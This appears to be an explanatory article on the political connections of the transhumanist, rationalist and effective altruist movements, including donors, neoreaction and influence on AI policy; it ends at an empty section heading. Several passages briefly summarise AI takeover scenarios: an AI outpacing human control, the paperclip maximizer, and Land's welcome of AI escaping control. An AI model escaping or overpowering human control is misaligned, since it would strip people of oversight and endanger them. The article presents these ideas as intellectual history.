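# Political ties of the transhumanist and rationalist movements, and how they affect the reception of AI risk

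## What the movements are and where their politics began

The argument that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity developed largely within the small transhumanist, rationalist and, later, effective altruist movements. Their members call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The movements' funders, members and admirers have included libertarians, Democrats and socialists, as well as neoreactionaries, who reject democracy and equality. Critics on the left and the right now cite these connections in arguing over how seriously to take the warning about AI.

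Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing. It did not begin on the libertarian right. Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* points out that two socialist scientists, J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, anticipated its main concerns in the early twentieth century. The word "transhumanism" is usually credited to the biologist Julian Huxley, who supported eugenics. In the 1970s the futurist FM-2030 (born F.M. Esfandiary) described his politics as neither left nor right but "up".

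The libertarian strain came from California. James Hughes, a lecturer in health policy, opposed the libertarians in the movement's first political quarrel and is also its main chronicler. According to his *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), two graduate students, Max More and T.O. Morrow, started the journal *Extropy* in 1988, coining the title as the opposite of entropy. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. This organised, mostly libertarian transhumanism of the late 1980s and 1990s is called Extropianism. In 1997 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which was open to other political views.

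Singularitarianism is the belief that smarter-than-human AI is coming and that people should bring it about safely. The name comes from "the Singularity", a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used in a 1993 essay for the point at which such machines begin to improve themselves and human-directed history ends. Many extropians expected a similar upheaval, though not always from AI. In a poll of extropians in early 2002, only 21 per cent said they expected no single breakthrough to reshape the future, and the average date respondents gave for such a breakthrough was 2017.

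The rationalist community is younger. It grew around blogs about probability, cognitive bias and how to reason better: Overcoming Bias (2006), LessWrong (2009) and Slate Star Codex (2013, now Astral Codex Ten). Effective altruism, which got its name in 2011, uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and its followers give to global health and animal welfare as well as to work on AI. Longtermism is the doctrine that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Bostrom and two other Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, did much to develop it.

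The movements' leading figures overlap much more than their members do. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents, about one in five, called themselves effective altruists. Most singularitarians expected the Singularity by 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists did. Their politics differ too. In the 2002 poll, 56 per cent of extropians chose the label "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance". In a 2023 survey of 558 LessWrong users, 32 per cent called themselves liberal, 25 per cent libertarian and 22 per cent social democratic. Volunteers answered all of these surveys, so the shares are rough, but the gap is too wide to treat rationalists and extropians as the same group.

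### How the worry about AI spread

Concern about AI spread between these groups through a few people who belonged to more than one of them. In the 1990s, subscribers to the extropian mailing list included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer from Chicago who was still a teenager. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, a hostile but detailed essay, puts the list at about 100 people. Hughes mentions thousands of subscribers to the extropians' various lists over a decade, so the smaller figure may include only regular participants.

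Extropians sometimes discussed catastrophes that new technology might cause, but according to Hughes they generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth accepting for the benefits. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on their board, went further. When a critic asked him what the rise of robots would mean for society, he replied that what people did hardly mattered, since they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

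Yudkowsky at first shared the impatience. He wanted the Singularity as soon as possible because he thought it would end disease, hunger and death. Around 2000 he changed his mind, and Philosophy for Life gives the two thoughts behind the change. A superintelligent AI might regard humans as competitors and become so capable so quickly that nobody could stop it. Or it might carry out a harmless order with too much zeal: told to make paperclips, it would turn all the matter it could reach into paperclips. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to create, took up the problem of building a "friendly AI" that would do neither. (The essay has him abandoning that institute and launching the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, in 2005. In fact MIRI is the Singularity Institute under a later name.)

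Bostrom brought the subject into academia. The WTA's founding declaration, which he and several dozen collaborators began drafting in 1998, already included a warning that intelligent life might go extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who was not a transhumanist, argued in *Wired* that self-replicating technologies, including intelligent robots, were so dangerous that the world should give up research on them. Transhumanists debated whether anyone could enforce such a ban and what else might work. Bostrom published a paper on human extinction scenarios soon afterwards, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

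Meanwhile, Yudkowsky and Hanson were writing together on Overcoming Bias. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays on reasoning to a new site, LessWrong, where AI was a central topic. LessWrong also brought people into effective altruism. In a 2014 survey, 31 per cent of effective altruists said they first heard of the movement there. By 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2 per cent, as the movement found other ways to reach people.

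Critics who trace the fear of AI back to the extropians are right that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were involved with the movement. The critics' case is weaker if they mean that the fear came from extropian doctrine, because both men reached their view by breaking with the optimism of the extropian mailing list. Hughes did see one political affinity that survived the break. He thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, and he later made a similar point about friendly AI, which he saw as a task for a small group of programmers, with no role for governments. That fits the early Singularity Institute better than Bostrom's circle. Under the FAQ that accompanied the WTA declaration, transhumanists had a duty to help shape public policy against catastrophe.

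### Libertarian and democratic transhumanists

More set out the extropians' creed in a short list of principles that he revised for more than a decade. In the early 1990s the five principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order was the political principle, and an early text of *The Extropian Principles* explains it as support for "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes". The phrase draws heavily on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that order can emerge from free exchange without anyone planning it. The journal applied this principle in essays on private law and private digital currencies. It also urged readers to avoid taxes where they could, and treated the US Food and Drug Administration as the great enemy because the agency kept people from drugs they wanted to try.

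More softened the creed in version 3.0, which Hughes dates to 2000 but which More published in 1998 as *The Extropian Principles*. While drafting it, he at one point defended an explicit statement in favour of markets as "one of the things that clearly differentiates Extropianism from other brands of transhumanism". By October he had told the list, in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), that he had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", a principle that favours the rule of law and opposes authoritarian control. In his commentary he also denied that extropianism was "libertarian" and said that it could suit several kinds of liberal society. His followers seem to have moved less than he did, since the poll with the 56 per cent figure came more than three years later. In the same poll, however, 18 per cent placed themselves on the American liberal left.

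Hughes wanted the same technologies as the extropians, but under different rules. He held that they had kept the Enlightenment's legacy of liberty but set it against equality and solidarity. In the conclusion to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he argued on largely practical grounds that people fear new technology when they expect it to harm them or to benefit only the rich, and that the market alone cannot reassure them. Trade unions resist automation less when their members can count on retraining and a safety net. He reasoned that the public would likewise accept expensive life-extension treatments more readily if the state tested them for safety and subsidised access. Hughes granted that this would slow innovation in the short term but expected it to speed innovation up in the long term. He also thought no market would pay for some projects, such as settling space.

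The extropians rejected any such bargain because they thought it gave up the individual autonomy they were defending. At their 2001 conference Greg Burch, one of their leaders, described the movement as surrounded by religious, Green and socialist opponents, and called individual autonomy "fundamentally incompatible" with the limits that both conservatives and progressives wanted to impose. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether regulation would make the public willing to accept enhancement or give its opponents the means to stop it. Neither side had much evidence, since most of the technologies did not exist.

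They did agree that the old party lines were a poor guide. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) sorted twentieth-century politics along an economic and a cultural axis, then added a third for attitudes to technologies that alter human beings. A socialist and a libertarian could agree on the third axis while disagreeing about taxes. In *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review of Hughes's 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* for the libertarian magazine Reason, the reviewer accepted that the new divide would be between transhumanists and their opponents, but called the book "wrongheaded" and expected libertarians to win the future.

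### The struggle over the World Transhumanist Association

Both wings belonged to the WTA. Its founders had declared that transhumanism supported no particular party or platform, and in their FAQ they treated taxation and free public services as legitimate responses if enhancement made inequality worse. In February 2002, after a neo-Nazi eugenics site had joined a ring of transhumanist websites, the association voted to declare all doctrines of racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism.

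Hughes was by then helping to reorganise the WTA. He announced his essay to the extropians in a message headed *The Politics of Transhumanism*, which he signed as a member of the WTA's executive committee, and some of them suspected that he meant to use the association to promote left-wing politics. He reported soon afterwards that these worries had mostly died down. He became executive director in 2004 and stepped down in November 2006. According to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), a sympathetic blog post, he mainly wanted more time for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he and Bostrom had founded in 2005. In his own surveys of the membership in 2003, 2005 and 2007, left-wing transhumanists outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one.

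The WTA, by then renamed Humanity+, held a board election in January 2009. Hughes has since described it as a takeover, writing that libertarians and singularitarians campaigned to push out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and the head of a project to build self-governing cities at sea. There was discontent on the libertarian side. In Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), a blogger who preferred "freedom, and getting things done directly" complained that the organisation now gave too much thought to policy, government and control. Friedman did join the board, but Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009), a notice from an affiliate whose members could vote, names him as one of eight new directors, with a term for that year only. The list of names cannot confirm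 an organised campaign, so the claim of a takeover rests on the account of Hughes, whose side lost.

By January 2015, Zoltan Istvan was running for US president as the candidate of a Transhumanist Party, which promised to put science, health and technology at the forefront of American politics. British transhumanists were writing a manifesto for that year's UK general election. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of the movement, called Istvan's campaign "wacky" and described transhumanism as too academic and too remote from everyday concerns to win votes.

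### Four kinds of tie

Transhumanists and their successors have had no major political party of their own, and their connections to politics have mostly been through individuals. These connections differ in what can be concluded from them.

Financial ties are the easiest to document. *Libertarians Diss Democracy*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, records that the investor Peter Thiel gave $3.5 million in 2006 to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds anti-ageing research. A gift like this is good evidence of what the donor wanted to exist, but little evidence of how the recipients vote.

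Party membership can be misleading evidence of belief. Natasha Vita-More, a leading extropian and More's wife, won a local office in Los Angeles on the Green Party ticket in 1992, on a platform of transhumanism. Her party affiliation alone would have suggested the opposite of her actual position in the movement's main dispute. She left after one year of a two-year term because, she said, the Greens were "too far left and too neurotically geared toward environmentalism".

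Personal contact is the weakest evidence of a political tie. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, and talked about when each had first wanted to change the world. The New Atlantis published a photograph, which shows that the men met and were willing to appear together. A claim that one influenced another's politics would need more evidence.

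People can share ideas without having met. Thomas reports that Elon Musk has called a paper by Bostrom "Likely the most important paper ever written" and described MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* as a close match for his own philosophy. This praise is evidence of what Musk believes, or wants to be seen as believing, but not of Bostrom's or MacAskill's politics.

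## Peter Thiel, neoreaction and the rationalist blogs

Peter Thiel's gifts to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute are the best-documented link between the early warnings about AI and the political right. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and later became a major Republican donor. Critics also cite a link to neoreaction, whose founder, Curtis Yarvin, used to comment on Overcoming Bias. Tax filings and donor lists record Thiel's gifts, while the argument about neoreaction depends mostly on who wrote what on which blog.

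### What Thiel paid for

Thiel first supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by matching other people's donations. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he put up $100,000 for a fundraising drive that ran from December 2005 to February 2006, and he joined the institute's board of advisers that February. In May 2006, the institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford University, which became an annual conference on AI and other future technologies.

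In 2011, a LessWrong reader who was deciding whether to donate to the institute examined its tax filings in a post headed *SIAI*, the institute's initials. The reader found that Thiel had given $125,000 in 2007 and that two other donors had given a combined $198,000 that year. The reader had expected a broad base of small donations, but found that most of the revenue came from Thiel and several other big donors.

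By 2010 the institute relied on Thiel even more. In a February 2011 interview with Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the institute's staff estimated that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. That was between a third and a half of the institute's income, and about half of what it spent in a year.

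The staff also cited Thiel's support when Karnofsky objected that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute's mission. They answered that its two biggest supporters were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky already knew of Thiel's support, and it had not persuaded him. He was more interested in Tallinn, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, without finding anyone.

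The April 2026 edition of *Top Contributors*, a donor list published by the institute, now called MIRI, shows a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. The three dated gifts above come to less than a third of that, so most of the money must have arrived in other years. MIRI lists the foundation as a past contributor, meaning that it has given less than $500 in the last five years. Tallinn has given slightly more than Thiel, and the largest donor on the list, Open Philanthropy, has given $15.9 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* adds three anonymous cryptocurrency investors who each gave at least half a million dollars. Thiel was therefore very important to the institute when it was small, though his donations are now a minor part of its financial history.

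AI was only one of Thiel's interests. Besides his gift to research on ageing, he had reportedly given $1.25 million by 2011 to Patri Friedman's project to build cities at sea. These gifts suggest an interest in ambitious technology and in escaping existing governments more than a particular fear of AI. There is also little sign that his money came with a political programme. The work that staff described to Karnofsky consisted of decision theory, academic papers, recruitment and books on rationality.

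Thiel's connection with the institute also helped fund AI development. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Yudkowsky's circle put Thiel in touch with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind in London. Thiel became one of its first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" when few people took the idea of general AI seriously. OpenAI also named Thiel among its backers when it launched in December 2015. These investments are hard to reconcile with the view that his donations show he wanted AI slowed down.

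### From patron to opponent

As Yudkowsky lost hope that his institute could work out how to build a friendly AI, he began to argue that nobody should build a superintelligence. Thiel, by contrast, had come to believe that technological progress outside computing had largely stalled since the 1970s, partly because of fear of technology. In a talk to the Oxford Union in January 2023, he complained that people in Yudkowsky's circle had turned from transhumanists into Luddites.

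In 2025 he put the quarrel in religious terms. In a June interview with the *New York Times* he discussed the Antichrist, the deceiver whom some Christians expect to rule the world before the end of history, and suggested the climate activist Greta Thunberg as a candidate. He had already lectured on the subject off the record at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin, according to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* In September he began a series of four closed lectures in San Francisco.

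The *Washington Post* obtained recordings of the series. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes the opening lecture on 15 September. Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist in earlier centuries, but in this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and added, "It’s someone like Greta or Eliezer." In the second lecture, Reason (2025) reported, he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for a world government to stop science. He therefore described Yudkowsky as the type of person the Antichrist would be, or as one of the Antichrist's followers, but did not claim to have identified the Antichrist.

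The wording is well attested, although Thiel meant the lectures to stay private. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to him, also obtained transcripts. Its article *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* reports that the newsletter's author checked them against audio and that Reuters, the *Guardian* and the *Post* also confirmed them. Thiel's organisation did not answer the author's request for comment.

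Thiel starts from the idea that the Antichrist will come to power by promising peace and safety. He argues that people who are frightened enough of nuclear war, climate change or AI will accept a single world authority that offers to protect them. To keep its promise, that authority has to control any science that might be dangerous, and the result is a stagnant tyranny that nobody can leave. Thiel also thinks that AI is the only promising way out of the present stagnation, so he sees a campaign to stop AI as a step towards that tyranny. He can accept that AI might be dangerous and still think the proposed remedy is worse.

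Thiel has continued to develop the argument. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) described him as linking climate activism with scepticism about AI wherever either came with demands for far-reaching regulation. He repeated the lectures in Rome in March, and by July he had published a second essay on the theme in the religious journal *First Things*. According to Fortune (2026), the essay's Antichrist is a well-meaning administrator who talks about ethics and global coordination and "appeals to existential risk" to justify sweeping powers.

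Thiel's description of what his opponents want is partly fair. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom argued that if some future technology made mass destruction cheap and easy, only much stronger global governance and very intrusive policing might prevent a catastrophe. His argument is conditional, but it is close to what Thiel fears. Yudkowsky's proposal is narrower. He wants an international treaty that halts the race to superintelligence, and he has not called for an end to science in general, most of which could continue under such a treaty. The treaty would still need inspections and enforcement, and Thiel does disagree with him about those.

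Thiel's critics suspect a simpler motive, self-interest. *Fortune* observed that his Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him, and Gizmodo's writer remarked that in his theology evil always seems to threaten his business interests. *Reason* found his hostility to world government recognisably libertarian. Both readings may be right, but self-interest in AI cannot fully explain his views. He warned of a false peace under a world state in his 2007 essay *The Straussian Moment*, three years before he met DeepMind's founders.

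In 2010 a sceptic could have cited Thiel's gifts to MIRI to call the warning about AI a libertarian billionaire's project. That argument is weaker now, because Thiel has become one of the best-known opponents of that warning and MIRI has continued without his money.

### Yarvin, Anissimov and the charge of neoreaction

Starting in 2007, Yarvin, a programmer, set out the neoreactionary doctrine on his blog *Unqualified Reservations*, under the name Mencius Moldbug. He argued that elected governments do not really govern, because universities and the press decide what officials and voters may think. He wanted to replace democracy with a state run like a company, under a chief executive whom voters could not remove. In 2012 the British philosopher Nick Land gave the movement its other name in his essay *The Dark Enlightenment*.

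Yarvin was an early commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson had launched. In 2010 the two held a public debate about Hanson's proposal for "futarchy", under which voters would choose a country's goals and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to achieve them. Hanson wanted to improve how democracies make decisions, while Yarvin wanted to abolish elections.

Thiel is sometimes cited as the link between Yarvin and Yudkowsky. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in Yarvin's software company, Tlon, and in emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin boasted that he had been "coaching Thiel". The investment is documented, but the coaching claim rests on Yarvin's word. Even if both are true, they don't connect Yarvin with Yudkowsky, since two people can have the same investor and nothing else in common.

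The neoreactionaries and the rationalists disagree about AI. In his essay *There Is No AI Risk*, Yarvin argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and would not give a machine power over the world. Land expects machine intelligence to escape human control and has written enthusiastically about the prospect. Neither holds the view that AI is a threat to humanity that people should prevent, so that view can hardly have come from neoreaction.

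Michael Anissimov is a closer connection, because he worked for the institute. It appointed him advocacy director in 2004 and media director in 2009. He left in January 2013, after it had sold the Singularity Summit and cut back its public outreach. According to Timelines Wiki, he left because of those changes and remained a supporter and volunteer. During 2013 he was arguing for monarchy and became one of the main writers on *More Right*, a neoreactionary group blog whose name was a play on LessWrong.

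His career shows that a person could move from one movement to the other. He wrote for *More Right* after he had left the institute's staff, so his case does not show that the institute promoted neoreaction. No other employee is known to have made the same move.

Yudkowsky repudiated *More Right* in November 2013, after TechCrunch mentioned LessWrong in an article on neoreaction. He replied that the blog was not an acknowledged offshoot of LessWrong, which did not link to it. "We are not part of a neoreactionary conspiracy," he wrote, and described LessWrong as explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment. He added that he tried not to dismiss ideas just because they were unpopular, but in this case he had read a rebuttal by Scott Alexander, found it convincing and looked no further.

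### Scott Alexander's two essays

Alexander is the pen name of Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist who became known through his posts on LessWrong before starting Slate Star Codex. He appears on MIRI's list of past donors, with $45,500. In March 2013 he published a long exposition of neoreaction, written as persuasively as he could, and said he would answer it later. His answer, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, followed in October and was roughly 30,000 words long.

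The FAQ mainly argues about facts. Yarvin and Anissimov had claimed that life in the West became more violent and disordered as monarchy gave way to democracy, and that a secure king, unlike an elected politician, has no reason to oppress his subjects. Alexander took such claims one at a time. He answered the first with figures on crime and war covering longer periods, and the second with the record of real monarchs, who faced plots, rebellions and disputed successions and often responded with great cruelty. He did not treat the doctrine's wickedness as enough to refute it, so readers tempted by neoreaction had some reason to take the FAQ seriously.

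Alexander nevertheless found some of the movement's claims interesting, and he was franker about this in private. In February 2021, just after a *New York Times* article about his blog, an acquaintance, Topher Brennan, published an email that he said Alexander had sent him in 2014. Its author considered neoreactionary writing mostly rubbish, with occasional valuable insights. He thought "human biodiversity", a label for claims about inherited differences between races, was probably partly correct or at least hard to disprove. He said he criticised reactionaries in public because posts about them brought his blog more readers, and because he hoped to improve their thinking and spread what was good in it.

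Alexander rejected monarchy in private as well as in public, so the email does not show that the FAQ was insincere. But it weakens the claim that he engaged with neoreaction only to refute it. On race in particular, he seems to have been closer to the people he was debating than his readers could have known from the FAQ.

### How many readers were neoreactionaries

Surveys of LessWrong users give a rough count of the neoreactionaries among them. In 2016, 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.9 per cent, identified as neoreactionary. Alexander's surveys of his own readers, which have drawn several thousand responses in most years, show much the same mix of liberals, social democrats and libertarians as LessWrong's, with a low single-digit percentage of neoreactionaries.

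The volunteers who answered were probably more committed than the average reader. Neoreactionaries may have been less willing to take the survey, or to use a label that had become notorious. But even if only one in five neoreactionaries had identified themselves in 2016, their true share would still have been below 5 per cent.

A survey of readers is a poor guide to what visitors saw in the comments, because most readers never comment. Twenty-eight people who write every day can set the tone of a comment section. Neoreactionaries were conspicuous enough at Slate Star Codex that Alexander eventually banned the word "neoreaction" from the comments, after which regulars began calling them "Death Eaters", after the villains in the Harry Potter books. Critics who remember seeing many neoreactionaries there and defenders who cite the survey may both be reporting accurately.

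### The norm of open debate

Neoreactionaries could take part because rationalists believed in answering bad ideas rather than excluding the people who held them. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2007 essay: "Bad argument gets counterargument. Does not get bullet." Rationalists also admire "steelmanning", which means restating an opponent's position in its strongest form before attacking it. Alexander's exposition of neoreaction was an example.

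The same people were wary of ordinary politics. In *Politics Is the Mind-Killer*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky warned that people treat political arguments as soldiers, defending those on their own side whatever their merits. He advised readers not to use current party disputes as examples when discussing other subjects. This may have unintentionally helped the neoreactionaries. LessWrong's users had learned to avoid quarrels between Democrats and Republicans, but a theory of why all democracies fail could pass for political science.

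The norm had a drawback even if nobody was converted. People who are unwelcome everywhere else will gather wherever they are tolerated, and others may leave because they do not want to debate whether their race is less intelligent. Alexander himself described the first effect in 2017, when he wrote that anyone who founds a community on the promise that it will never hold a witch-hunt will attract "three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches". His steelman carried a further risk because, for seven months, his readers had an attractive statement of neoreaction from a writer they trusted and no full reply.

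Elizabeth Sandifer makes a more theoretical criticism in *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017), a book about Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land. She focuses on what the three writers have in common, above all a confidence that a clever outsider can reason from first principles to conclusions that the experts have missed. She does not call Yudkowsky a neoreactionary. Her criticism has some merit, because rationalists did train themselves to follow an argument even when its conclusion sounded absurd. But the habit does not predict which conclusions a person will reach. It led some of the same readers to give away much of their income, or to worry about the suffering of insects.

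Defenders of the norm reply that neoreaction already had a following, and that ignoring it would have left its factual claims unanswered. Alexander's FAQ is their best example, since few other critics had examined those claims in such detail, and at least one reader, Yudkowsky, said it had settled the matter for him. They also argue that a forum that rejected every disreputable idea would have rejected the idea of a machine taking over the world, which most academics in the 2000s thought was ridiculous.

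Nobody appears to have tracked readers over time, so it is hard to say whether the debates drew more people towards neoreaction than they put off. The low survey figures fit the defenders' account, but they would be about as low if the debates had changed few minds in either direction.

The norm's own supporters limited it. In 2009 Yudkowsky warned LessWrong's users that online communities die when their moderators are too squeamish to remove bad contributors. For years, Alexander's readers had held a weekly discussion of the "culture war" on a Reddit forum named after his blog, where they argued about race, gender and immigration under strict rules of politeness. In February 2019 he announced that he had asked the moderators to move it elsewhere. He still defended the discussion as valuable, but people had come to associate him with its reputation, and he described harassment by people who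 held him responsible for the worst things posted there.

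## Effective altruist money and staff in parties and governments

Effective altruists came to party politics later than the libertarian transhumanists, with far more money, and gave most of it to Democrats. They also lean left themselves. In the movement's 2019 survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 72 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left and just over 3 per cent on the right or centre right. About 2,500 people chose to answer, many of them outside the United States. The question covered the political spectrum rather than parties, so the share of Democrats is unknown, but there cannot have been many Republicans.

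Effective altruism's biggest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving, MIRI's largest donor, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2016 the couple pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump, and in 2020 Moskovitz gave more than $20 million to support Joe Biden. They made these gifts personally, because US tax law bars charities from supporting candidates.

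### Bankman-Fried's donations

Sam Bankman-Fried connected his political giving more directly to effective altruism. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working for a charity. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, gave about $5 million to groups supporting Biden in 2020, and disclosed about $40 million in donations for the 2022 midterm elections. Almost all of that went to Democrats, and only George Soros gave the party more.

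More than half of it went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Protect Our Future promised to back candidates who would work to prevent pandemics, a long-standing effective altruist cause. But The Intercept (2022) discussed it alongside the crypto industry's super PACs. The group had spent $2 million on Lucy McBath, a Georgia congresswoman, and endorsed Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman who supported crypto. Bankman-Fried was also lobbying Congress over crypto regulation at the time, so effective altruism alone cannot explain his donations.

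Bankman-Fried also gave to Republicans, but in secret. Shortly after FTX collapsed in November 2022, he told the blogger Tiffany Fong that he had given both parties about the same amount, and that he had hidden the Republican gifts because journalists would have been outraged. Court records confirm only part of this. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, gave about $24 million in his own name, mainly to Republicans. In September 2023 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions, since the money had come from Bankman-Fried's companies. Nishad Singh, another executive, who had given to Democrats, pleaded guilty to a similar charge.

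Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to make more than $100 million in political donations. They dropped the campaign finance charge against him because the Bahamas had not extradited him for it, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023 and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The donations reveal little about the politicians who benefited. A CoinDesk analysis, cited in MEXC's *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, found that Bankman-Fried or other FTX executives had supported 196 members of Congress, more than a third of the total, and probably few of those members were interested in effective altruism.

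### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), Protect Our Future spent $11 million to support him. Flynn had grown up in Oregon but had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. Local people wondered why a stranger had so much money behind him, and one called him "Mr. Creepy Funds".

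Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the primary with about 37 per cent of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 18 per cent. The money had made an unknown candidate the runner-up, but it was also his opponents' best argument against him.

### How the fellowships work

Charities cannot fund political campaigns, but they can pay the salaries of policy advisers. The best-known programme of this kind is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started in 2022 with a grant of about $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Horizon recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology and trains them in how government works. Congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks then interview the candidates and choose among them. Horizon pays the fellows for up to two years, so their hosts do not have to.

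In October 2023 Politico reported that current and former Horizon fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. These offices were helping to decide government policy on AI.

Disclosure rules depend on where a fellow works. A senator who takes on someone with an outside salary for more than 90 days must report who is paying it. The House allows fellowships that mainly educate the fellow, and forbids offices from assigning duties that would benefit the sponsor. Federal agencies can borrow staff from non-profit organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. These fellows must obey the same conflict-of-interest laws as other officials, but any financial disclosure forms they file are usually confidential. Disclosure of the original source of the money depends on the type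 of donor. A private foundation must list its grants in a public tax return, while a public charity such as Horizon does not have to name its donors publicly.

These rules work best against a sponsor with a financial interest, such as a company seeking a contract. They do little to restrict Open Philanthropy's main interest, which was to persuade governments to take the dangers of AI and engineered diseases seriously. Moskovitz also had a financial interest, as an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Critics object that a donor with strong opinions should not pay for the people who advise Congress on the same subject.

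Defenders can point out that placing fellows in government is a much older practice than effective altruism. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and in 2023 it placed a group of AI fellows there with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so without fellows its offices would probably rely more on lobbyists. This is a good argument for fellowships in general, but a weaker one for having one donor pay for so many of the fellows who work on a single issue.

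A fellow's placement shows that a donor's money put someone close to a decision. To show that this changed the decision, someone would have to trace what the fellow wrote or advised, and for most fellows, nobody outside their offices has done so.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND, a large research organisation that works mainly for the US government, is a clearer case. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and later ran an intelligence research agency. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He then worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House before joining RAND in 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for research on AI and biosecurity.

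Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October that year. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, well above what any known model had then used, and to share their safety test results. It also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. RAND confirmed to Politico that its staff had helped draft the order, and Politico found that the reporting rules closely followed RAND's recommendations.

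This is much stronger evidence of influence than a fellow's job title, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy bought the policy. Officials had asked for RAND's help, and Matheny had worked on catastrophic risks for years before the grants. Much of the order also covered issues such as discrimination, privacy and jobs, which were not the movement's priorities. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

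### Dominic Cummings

The best-known connection in Britain was with a Conservative government. Dominic Cummings directed the campaign to leave the European Union in 2016 and was Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020. He blogged about forecasting, the failures of experts and the dangers of new technology, and linked to rationalist writers. In January 2020 he used his blog to invite "weirdos and misfits with odd skills" to apply for jobs in Downing Street.

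One recruit, Andrew Sabisky, who had done well in forecasting tournaments, resigned within weeks, after newspapers reported his past remarks about eugenics, race and intelligence. Critics thought his hiring showed the same tolerance for such ideas that they had seen on the rationalist blogs.

Cummings had a more lasting effect on science funding. He had pressed for a British version of ARPA, the American agency that paid for early work on the internet, and in 2021, after he had left office, the government announced the Advanced Research and Invention Agency with a budget of £800 million. The agency began a £59 million programme on AI safety in 2024, more than three years after he left government. His tie to the rationalists is one of shared ideas, and he took from them mostly an interest in prediction and in how institutions fail. There is no sign that effective altruist money was involved.

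### Anthropic, Public First and Leading the Future

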